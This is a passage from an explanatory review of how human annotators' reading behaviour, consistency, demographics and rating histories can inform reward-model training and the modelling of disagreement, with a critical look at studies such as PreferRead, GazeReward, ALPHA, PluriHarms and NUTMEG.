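Suppose someone averages 300 milliseconds a word, with a standard deviation of 100. A word that took them 420 milliseconds has a z-score of 1.2 and goes into bin 5. Averaging the three annotators' bins for each word gives a map of which words got the most attention. Because the bins are relative to each reader's own average, a fast reader and a slow reader can have identical maps. The researchers record speed separately, in milliseconds per word.

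To record reading order, they divide each item into the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and count a visit to a section only if it lasts at least a second. The length of a reading path is the number of moves between sections, so reading the prompt, then response A, then response B gives a length of 2. Going back to A makes the length 3 and counts as re-reading A. Going back and forth between the responses counts as a loop.

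Finally, the researchers dropped trials in which the person read less than 10% of the words (1.9% of trials). They set the limit low because a clear-cut choice can take little reading. Even careful readers fall well short of 100%, because the cursor crosses words like "a" and "the" too quickly for them to be counted as read. On average, participants covered 55% of the words in the responses.

### What PreferRead shows about annotators

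Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected response in 25%. When they re-read anything, the chosen response was the last thing they returned to 74% of the time. Few annotators re-read in all ten trials or in none. They did not re-read more when the two responses were more similar, which suggests that re-reading does not come simply from difficulty in telling the responses apart.

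Many annotators decided before reaching the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one, mostly towards the end of the text. Their preferences therefore may not reflect the whole response. For example, an error in the last paragraph may not have influenced the choice because the annotator never saw it.

Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If people choose each of two options about equally often, this means two annotators pick the same response about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

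The researchers then compared pairs of annotators who agreed with pairs who disagreed. Annotators who agreed re-read more and looped less than those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also had longer paths (2.56 moves against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Both groups covered almost the same share of the words (57% against 58%), so there is no sign here that skimming led to disagreement.

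These differences are too small to reveal much about any single judgment. Reading speed differs by 7%, and path length by one extra move in about seven judgments. Path length has a standard deviation of 0.97, so if it were roughly normally distributed, someone who saw one path from each group and guessed that the longer one came from the disagreeing group would be right about 54% of the time. Re-reading is also only weakly associated with agreement. The reported statistic, from a test on about 3,000 observations, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

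It is also unclear whether the differences come from the annotators or the items, because a confusing pair of responses can both slow everyone down and divide them. When three people split two to one, each member of the majority belongs to one agreeing pair of annotators and one disagreeing pair, so comparing the two kinds of pair does not separate dissenters from the majority. Comparing the lone dissenter with the other two on the same item would come closer to showing whether dissenters read differently. The tests also treat the pairs of annotators as independent even though each person judged ten items and belonged to several pairs, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

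The sample also limits the findings. Of the 300 participants, 80% were white, 11% were Black and 3% were Asian. The nine Asian participants made about 90 judgments between them, so the dataset can't establish whether slow reading or looping means the same thing in different ethnic groups. All the participants were also native English speakers. Someone who reads English as a second language might read slowly on every item, however sure they were of the answer. A rule that treated slow reading as a warning sign could then count against whole groups of annotators.

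Blurring the text also changes the task. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because they found it fun or felt more focused, and seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down. Going back to a paragraph takes more effort when people have to uncover it again, so they may re-read more often or skip less with normal text. De Langis and colleagues accept the unnatural interface because it allows them to collect reading data on a large scale, and they recommend adjusting pay for the slower work. Researchers who want to train on the resulting labels could give some of the same items to other annotators with normal text, to check whether blurring changes what people choose as well as how they read.

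### Re-reading as care or as doubt

De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly having low confidence. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that re-reading is associated with agreement, which they take as a sign of careful review. A developer who gave less weight to every judgment that involved re-reading would discount more than half the dataset, including judgments that were slightly more likely to match other people's.

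Annotators who agreed re-read more often yet had shorter paths, even though every return to a section makes the path longer. The number of returns may explain this conflict: people who agree may tend to go back once, perhaps to check the response they have settled on, while people who disagree may be more likely to go back several times. The finding about loops fits this explanation, but the paper defines a loop as at least one trip back and forth in one passage and at least two in another, so it does not give a clear threshold for a flag.

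PreferRead also has no direct measure of confidence. Agreement is a poor substitute, since a person can hold a minority opinion with complete certainty. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each choose one image from each of 60 AI-generated pairs in a laboratory while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

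People looked back at the image they chose slightly more often than at the other one (3.3 times against 2.9). In the final second before the decision, their gaze moved towards the chosen image at every level of confidence, so going back to a favourite seems to be a normal part of choosing. People switched between the images more often when their confidence was low (0.38 times a second) than when it was high (0.31). The number of switches in a trial predicted whether a choice was made with high confidence with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category.

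Switching is therefore a better candidate than re-reading for detecting doubt, though a flag based on it would still be wrong a third of the time. Images are also easier to compare than text. People can take in two pictures at a glance, and the average decision took 11 seconds, but someone comparing two long answers may need to switch between them just to remember what each one said.

### Eye tracking in reward models

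A reward model normally receives only the text of a prompt and a response. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added information about gaze, apparently for the first time. Its system, GazeReward, uses a separate model trained on recordings of people reading English text. Given a new response, this model predicts reading measures for each word, such as how long a typical reader would look at it. A small neural network converts the predictions into the same form as the reward model's internal representations of words. The system then either adds them to those representations or places them in front of the text as extra input. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

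The researchers tested GazeReward on HelpSteer2 and on OASST1, a dataset of chatbot conversations written and rated by volunteers. The best version built on the Llama 3 8B language model raised accuracy on OASST1 from 65.5% to 71.5%. On HelpSteer2 it raised accuracy from 53.3%, hardly better than guessing, to 62.4%. The HelpSteer2 test set had only 364 pairs, so each of those accuracies has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

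None of this gaze came from the annotators. GazeReward calculates it from the response, so two people who disagree about a response have exactly the same predicted gaze. If $g(x, y)$ is the predicted gaze for prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$r\big(x, y, g(x, y)\big)$$

which still depends only on the text. The extra input may help the reward model to notice words that matter to readers, and so to predict the recorded label. It cannot help the model to represent a disagreement, or to tell a careful judgment from a careless one.

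Predicted gaze also seems to lose some of the information in real gaze. When Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded people reading OASST1 responses, readers spent about a fifth of a standard deviation more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The gap was slightly larger on items where all three participants had agreed, but predicted gaze for those items showed no significant difference between chosen and rejected responses. These labels come from the original dataset rather than the participants' own choices, so the result is stronger evidence of how people read better- and worse-rated text than of how they read what they personally preferred.

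Later work on the approach changes how the reward model represents predicted gaze. A reader whose eyes rest on one word also picks up some of the text around it, especially to the right in a language written from left to right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share that goes from position $j$ to position $i$ is proportional to

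$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls the width of the spread and can differ between left and right. (The positions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.) The system learns both widths during training. In one set of runs on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, a token four places to the right gets 51% as much of the reading time as the central token does, slightly more than the 46% for the token immediately to the left.

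Accuracy in those runs rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. It also rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback. The baseline in each case is GazeReward, not a text-only model. Much of the gain could come from smoothing out errors in the predicted gaze rather than from the resemblance to human reading. A version with the same width on both sides reached 74.2% on OASST1, a difference well within the variation between runs, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left.

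Chang and colleagues used gaze and mouse data from the people who made the choices to predict which response they preferred. On 695 comparisons between two responses, models given only the text were right about 55% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% using text length, gaze and mouse measures. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze measures and 61% without the mouse measures. Time spent on a response was among the most useful measures, and people were more likely to prefer a response if they had read further into it.

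The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. With every measure included, accuracy was 61%, still above the text-only models. The model may also have learned the habits of a small group, since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

Mouse data also proved more useful than webcam gaze for training chatbots. The researchers used each model's predictions to train eight small language models and had another AI system score the answers out of 10. Training on predictions from the model with mouse data but no gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for a text-only model. Adding webcam gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. A developer with a limited budget would do better to collect only mouse data, at least when responses are long enough to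 require scrolling.

A reward model that depends on mouse movements is also hard to use during RLHF, because it can score a new response only after a person has read it. GazeReward avoids this problem by predicting gaze from text, but it therefore has no information about individual annotators. The workers in Chang's study answered some demographic questions, but the preference models used only text and behaviour. Neither study tests whether combining traces with demographics represents differing opinions better than using either alone.

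### Responses to advertisements in place of annotation

Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, use "behaviour" in a different sense. Their dataset, ALPHA50M, draws on nearly 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public archive instead of on annotators. The archive breaks down an ad's audience on services such as Facebook and Instagram by region, age and gender. The idea is that what people give their attention to reflects what they think, and that advertising platforms already collect such information on a scale no annotation project could afford.

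Larger groups see more ads, so the researchers adjust for population. California accounted for 16% of one ad's views but has about 12% of the US population, so the ad reached Californians about a third more often than that share would predict. The researchers treat such differences as signs of interest and turn them into about 50 million training examples. In some, a language model must predict which group an ad appealed to most, or write an ad for a given group. In others, it must rewrite an ad that did well with one group so that it suits another, or make a weak ad more persuasive.

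Some evidence links ads to opinions. Regions with similar advertising profiles gave similar answers in Pew Research Center surveys, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. Training on the ads also brought models slightly closer to public opinion. On a large set of Pew questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's match with the US public rose from 83.6 to 85.2 out of 100, and its score for answering as a member of a specified group rose from 79.1 to 82.0. The improvement held for surveys conducted after the base model's training data ended, so memorised survey results can't explain all of it.

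However, who sees an ad depends heavily on whom the advertiser wants to reach. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list targeting among the causes of uneven delivery, but their population adjustment corrects only for the size of each group. If a company pays to show a truck ad to Texan men, the dataset will record Texan men as interested even if most of them scroll past. A model trained on it may learn advertisers' beliefs about each group, including stereotypes. Those beliefs could be accurate enough to produce the correlations with surveys. Repeating the analysis with clicks, or only with ads that advertisers aimed at everyone, would help separate the audience's interests from the advertisers' assumptions.

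ALPHA50M combines demographics with a kind of behaviour, but only as averages for large groups. It has no record of any individual comparing two responses, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a Texan man who disagrees with other Texan men had read the responses he was judging.

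## Telling a held opinion from a careless or unstable answer

Suppose everyone who reads a pair of responses prefers A, but one annotator in ten clicks at random without reading. About 5% of the votes will go to B, and a model that represents the full spread of votes will include a minority opinion that nobody holds. Now suppose 5% of annotators really prefer B. A developer who removes the annotators who agree least with everyone else may remove them. The votes look the same in both cases, so developers need other evidence before they model disagreement as opinion.

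Either a held opinion or a careless answer could often explain why annotators disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in a response played a part in 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. An annotator who liked a response containing an error may have noticed the error and liked the response anyway, which is an opinion, or may have missed it, perhaps by reading too quickly.

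### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to fill in the form. The idea comes from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever consideration is prominent, so a different wording might produce a different answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. For example, one PRISM annotator scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, and fits the person's related views.

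The researchers propose four tests of consistency.

| Test | What the researcher does | What inconsistency suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the same item again later | No opinion | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Reword | Asks for the same thing in other words | A preference constructed on the spot | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Reorder | Swaps the positions of the responses | Little effort, or choosing by position | Fix the task or screen annotators |
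| Compare related items | Checks answers that involve the same value | No settled position | Examine the content before deciding |

When an annotator fails a test, the cause remains uncertain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 59% of comparisons (17 of 29).

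Leaving ties aside, two different situations would produce 68% agreement. People might have firm opinions about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Or they might have a firm opinion about every pair but express it only 60% of the time, clicking at random when their attention lapses. Both answers would then reflect the opinion in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and match half the time in the rest, which again gives 68%. A record of how people read each pair might help distinguish these situations.

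How stable an answer is also depends on the question. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24, and ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average. Judging similarity is more descriptive than saying which response one would rather receive.

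None of the four tests can detect the problem noted earlier, where annotators each apply their own meaning of "helpful" consistently. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about what they thought the question meant. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical check for items that work differently in different groups. This check requires demographics or some other way of grouping people.

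### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, where people rated replies in their own conversations with chatbots, and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people recruited on Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To create the prompts, Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing ones, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

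Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. They counted a pair as a conflict when its two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

Some of the PRISM conflicts may not be contradictions, because the researchers matched prompts but people were scoring the replies. The replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicts, so in the other 71 the person was scoring a different text. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, gives 43,933 PRISM pairs with a conflict rate of 54.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. PRISM participants rated several models' replies to the same opening prompt, so the larger count may include many pairs of replies that deserved different scores.

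The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that three pairs made equivalent requests and four did not. In one of the four, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. A careful person could well rate those prompts differently, yet the four non-equivalent pairs account for roughly two-thirds of the 240 conflicts.

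The equivalent pairs are a cleaner test. The same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those two prompts averaged 80 and 65 across all raters, so either the wording influenced many people or they saw a difference that the researchers didn't.

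The researchers examined 44 conflicts in PRISM where the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 had failed the same test, so the classification depended on how the researchers read the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over routine greetings as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody has a real preference about such exchanges. Inattention could also explain some of the 44 conflicts, such as scores of 89 and 15 for the same accurate answer about geocaching. Because the researchers classified only conflicting answers, the results can't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

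### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured each PluriHarms annotator's consistency within themes such as self-harm or privacy. For annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the average variance of random selections of the same size from all that person's ratings. A value well below 1 means the person's ratings vary less within a theme than across themes, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences.

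The researchers divided the annotators at the median for consistency. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. To see how this might affect a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

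The detailed counts suggest a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). The headline figure seems to combine the two comparisons, which total 28 changes, or 18.7%. A developer would make only the first change, keeping the more consistent half.

A larger problem is that the measure can penalise good judgment. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts. Suppose each theme has five prompts of increasing severity, and an annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in every theme. She has applied one clear standard. But her ratings within each theme always cover the full range, while random selections of her ratings often don't, so her inconsistency score over 30 themes would be about 1.24. By the researchers' interpretation, that makes her ratings less stable than random grouping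 would produce. Someone who rated every self-harm prompt 95 and every privacy prompt 20 would get a much better score.

The 13-point gap could therefore mean that careless people underrate harm, or that people who distinguish between mild and severe requests rate fewer of them as very harmful. Repeating prompts would help settle this, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

Demographics did not predict which of 97 PluriHarms annotators would be inconsistent. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics had small effects in the model, none of them statistically significant at the 5% level. The behavioural variables did no better, but they were self-reports of things like social media use, not traces of how people judged. After accounting for these traits, differences between themes made up about half of the remaining variation, and differences between annotators only about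 a ninth. It would therefore make more sense to look for unreliable answers on particular topics than for unreliable kinds of people.

These results also show that checking only the demographics of the people a filter removes is not enough. The remaining sample could have the right mix of ages and ethnicities but far fewer people with a permissive view of harm.

### Noise models, inattention and cost

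One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that developers could use a richer noise model instead of sorting answers into types, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability parameter for each annotator. They reply that a single scale of noise treats an answer with no opinion behind it like an answer that depends on wording, although the two need different remedies. They add that noise models usually assume errors are symmetric, whereas less consistent annotators gave systematically lower harm ratings. This second argument depends on how well they measured inconsistency.

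Another objection is that people gave inconsistent answers because they weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but people can pass an occasional check and still skim a dull item. The researchers suggest monitoring completion times and reviewing unusually fast work.

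Cost is easier to address. In the paper's example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But a useful estimate of each person's consistency needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items, so the method would not work for PreferRead, whose annotators judged only ten pairs each. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

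### Filters that mistake dissent for spam

Many projects look for annotators with unusual labels instead of repeating items. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers. DICES-350 had 19 spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had 40 among 207. The filters ranked people by their agreement with others or by an estimate of how often they gave the "true" answer.

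On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. On DICES-350, the two better filters helped a little when they removed the lowest-ranked 2% to 4% of people. When more than about 5% were removed, all the filters pushed the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators, and most also reduced the variety of opinion.

Agreement with other annotators is a poor guide to whether someone answered carefully. Suppose 70% of annotators call each conversation safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 70% of the time, while a careful reader who sides with the minority on half the conversations will agree only 50% of the time. A filter based on agreement will therefore remove the careful reader first.

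Fleisig and colleagues found that most real spammers gave a similar mix of answers to other annotators, and that the recognisable ones were unusually repetitive. The result for DICES-350 is partly circular, because the dataset's creators had treated giving every conversation the same label as a sign of poor work. Still, a filter for erratic annotators will miss the repetitive ones. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence other than the labels, such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers.

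A filter can also remove some groups more than others. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, cites evidence that automated quality-control filters for image datasets disproportionately excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women.

### Modelling noise and group disagreement together

An alternative to filtering is to estimate people's reliability while allowing groups to disagree. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE, one of the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested. MACE assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator either gives it or spams. NUTMEG gives each item a separate true label for every group. If annotator $j$ belongs to group $k$, the chance that they give item $i$ the label $a$ is

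$$P(A_{ij} = a) = \theta_j \, \mathbf{1}[T_{ik} = a] + (1 - \theta_j)\, \xi_j(a)$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the group's label for the item, and $\mathbf{1}[T_{ik} = a]$ is 1 if that label is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The competence $\theta_j$ is the chance that the annotator is not spamming, and $\xi_j$ describes which labels they choose when they spam. An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who chooses evenly between two labels when spamming will give their group's label 90% of the time. The model estimates all these quantities together from the labels and each annotator's group, without using behavioural traces.

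In a simulation, 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, labelled 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods more often assigned the majority's labels to the minority, while NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's own labels. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which tends to underrate annotators whose disagreement is systematic.

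Small groups need many more labels. In a simulation with 10% spam, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a group that made up 30% of annotators, but even fifteen did not reach that accuracy for a group that made up 10%.

On real data, the researchers trained classifiers to predict how different demographic groups would rate politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave predictions closer to new annotators' ratings than training on majority votes, MACE labels or every individual label. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which the researchers attribute to disagreements that did not follow the demographic groups.

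That result points to NUTMEG's main limitation, which is its assumption that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried. A thoughtful woman who disagrees with most other women therefore looks like a spammer. The method protects minority opinions that follow a category on the demographic form, but most disagreement between individuals doesn't follow those categories. Evidence of how each person read the item could help, for instance by keeping the model from lowering its estimate of someone's competence when they dissent after careful reading.

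### Annotators who let AI do the judging

An annotator's label may also come from a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors who were supposed to supply human feedback for OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. The report relies on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

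Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They may not use AI-detection tools, which are considered unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Most of these signs appear only in written work, but a preference judgment can be a single click. Reviewers can still see how fast an annotator worked, but a quick choice can also mean that the better response was obvious.

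Using a chatbot to answer is particularly harmful in a dataset meant to represent different opinions. A chatbot will often give the same verdict on the same pair, so the annotator may pass a repeat test. If several annotators use similar chatbots, they will also tend to agree, and an agreement filter will rank them highly. The dataset will then attribute the chatbots' preferences to people of different ages and countries.

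*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) hired 165 crowdworkers to classify texts, disabled copying and pasting, and added bot checks. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still photograph the screen. An interface that records which text a worker uncovers could provide stronger evidence, because someone who sends a screenshot to a chatbot may never uncover most of it. A record showing little uncovered text would only show that the worker hadn't read the responses on the site, so it would justify a review rather than an automatic dismissal.

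Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Repeated items could expose the random choices. Deliberate sabotage can be consistent enough to look like a firm minority view, so developers also need some items where one response is plainly broken.

### Weighting answers before deleting them

The following procedure combines recommendations from Ghafouri et al. and Fleisig et al. with safeguards for minority opinions. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

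1. **Build checks into the task.** Repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and swap the order of some responses. Include a few items with an unmistakable answer and a "cannot judge" option. Collect enough judgments from each person to include 15 to 20 repeats.

2. **Look for evidence besides disagreement.** Failed repeats, missed test items and a trace with almost no reading are all reasons for suspicion, especially together. An unusual opinion is not. Nor is slow reading, which may only mean that the annotator is working in a second language.

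3. **Reduce weights gradually.** A reward model can minimise $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on judgment $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose six people choose A and four choose B, and two of the four have poor consistency scores. Giving those two a weight of 0.5 reduces support for B from 40% to 33%, while deleting them reduces it to 25%. Caution is sensible because 20 repeats give a rough estimate: someone who is truly consistent 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

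4. **Delete only on strong evidence.** Confirmed AI use and repeated failure on unmistakable items would qualify. If the only evidence is a person's pattern of labels, developers should be wary of removing more than the lowest-ranked few per cent. They should also keep the original records, so that others can try a different rule.

5. **Check who and what has gone.** Compare each demographic group's share of the total weight before and after cleaning, since careful-looking rules removed far more men than women from DICES-350. Then compare the spread of opinion within each group. If one view has shrunk much more than the others, someone should read the affected answers before training begins.

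## Predicting judgments from background and rating history

Even a clean dataset has large gaps, because each annotator judges only a small share of the items. A model that predicts how a particular person would judge a new text can fill those gaps and estimate how widely opinions would differ. It can use what the annotator reported about themselves, such as age or attitudes, and their rating history (the labels they gave other items). Researchers have mostly built these models to predict how offensive, toxic or polite someone would find a text, so the results apply only partly to choices between AI responses.

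### How a model represents an annotator

The prediction takes three steps. A language model turns the text of item $i$ into a list of numbers, $h_i$. The system represents annotator $j$ by another list of numbers, $e_j$, called an embedding. A learned function $\phi$ then combines the two and produces a probability for each possible label. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

$$P(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big)$$

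where softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each judgment is a separate training example. If three people rate a comment 0, 2 and 4, the model receives the comment three times, each time with a different annotator and a different answer. A model that received only the text would have to make the same prediction for all three people.

Some systems give each annotator a separate output layer instead of an embedding. This final set of weights turns $h_i$ into that person's label. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used this design in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) with 5,002 annotators, who had each labelled about 22 comments. The shared language model is trained on everyone's labels, but each output layer is trained only on its own annotator's. Twenty-two labels may be enough to learn whether someone is strict or lenient, but probably not much more. The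 system also cannot make individual predictions for a new annotator, who has no trained layer.

Embeddings need far fewer weights per person. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used two kinds. One is a list of numbers for each annotator, which the system adjusts during training. The other summarises the person's rating history. Each possible label, such as "very negative", has its own vector $E_l$, and the summary is the average of the vectors for the labels the person gave to other items:

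$$E_n = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} E_{l(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the set of other training items the person labelled. The system multiplies each embedding by a weight that depends on the text, so a person's habits can affect the prediction more for some texts than for others.

Adding both embeddings to the language model BERT raised its accuracy from 47% to 65% on a dataset in which 1,481 people rated how positive or negative sentences were. Four annotators used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate one sentence, which described older people facing blatant discrimination, and gave it −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four, while the model with embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

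That improvement depends on having earlier labels from the same person. When Deng and colleagues tested the model on annotators it had not been trained on, the embeddings reduced accuracy on the sentiment data from 44% to 38% and made little difference on four other datasets.

### Adding demographics and survey answers

Demographics are appealing because they are available before an annotator has rated anything. Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) combines embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. It lets a developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury, so it is a voting rule as well as a predictive model.

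Much of the research on demographics uses one dataset, in which about 17,000 Americans rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a five-point scale. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reports that jury learning's predictions on this dataset were off by an average of 0.81 points with demographics and 0.61 when the model was also given the annotator's identity. The paper's own approach describes each annotator in words instead.

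The model's input is a short description of the annotator followed by the comment. The description might state that the annotator is a white woman aged 55 to 64 who is politically independent and a parent. It can also include her survey answers, such as whether she has seen toxic comments and considers them a problem. Writing these facts as sentences lets the language model use what it learned about such people from its original training text, which could include stereotypes as well as useful knowledge.

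| Information about the annotator | Average error for one person's rating | Error in predicting the variance of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Fleisig and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of questions. Their model had the same average error, 0.79, with the full set of demographics as with only three facts about a person: their race, whether they think toxic posts are a problem, and which kinds of social media they use. Developers could therefore ask fewer intrusive questions, although race is still one of the three. The question about toxic posts is also close to the judgment being predicted, and a preference dataset would need its own equivalent.

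The ranking of individual questions is less reliable. The model's error was 0.88 with race alone, the same as with no information, and about 1.0 with gender alone. A model can learn to ignore a useless fact, so the higher error with gender suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

Another part of the model predicts which group a comment targets. The model can then estimate how members of that group would rate the comment, even when they are a small minority of the annotators. The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. This is a good use of demographics because it identifies people with a particular stake in the answer without assuming that they agree.

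### Demographic experts

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that a single network may learn the habits of the largest groups and neglect the rest. Their system, DEM-MoE, has several small networks called experts, as many as there are demographic groups. It joins the embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one input, $x$. A gate gives each expert a weight $p_j$, keeps the two or three experts with the largest weights, and adds up their outputs:

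$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j \, f_j(x)$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$. A final layer turns $h$ into a rating. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the experts to differ from one another. The researchers do not assign an expert to women or to older people. The system works out during training which experts to use for whom.

DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on the US toxicity dataset. It also did well on comments rated for offensiveness and on conversations between doctors and patients. On chatbot conversations from DICES, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's expert subnetworks help most when people disagree a lot, demographics predict their ratings, and each group has provided many labels.

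However, DEM-MoE did poorly in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which another team trained it on three datasets, including DICES and the same source of offensiveness ratings. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and non-offensive labels, was 0.505, while guessing would score 0.5. This doesn't prove that the original results were wrong, because the two studies prepared the labels differently and a system with so many settings is easy to tune badly. A developer should still compare the design with a simpler one.

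### Clusters of people who agree

A developer can also group annotators by how they label items, without asking who they are. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items they both labelled, correcting for chance. A standard clustering algorithm then groups annotators who tend to agree, usually into three clusters. The majority vote within each cluster sets that cluster's label for an item, and a model learns to predict every cluster's label.

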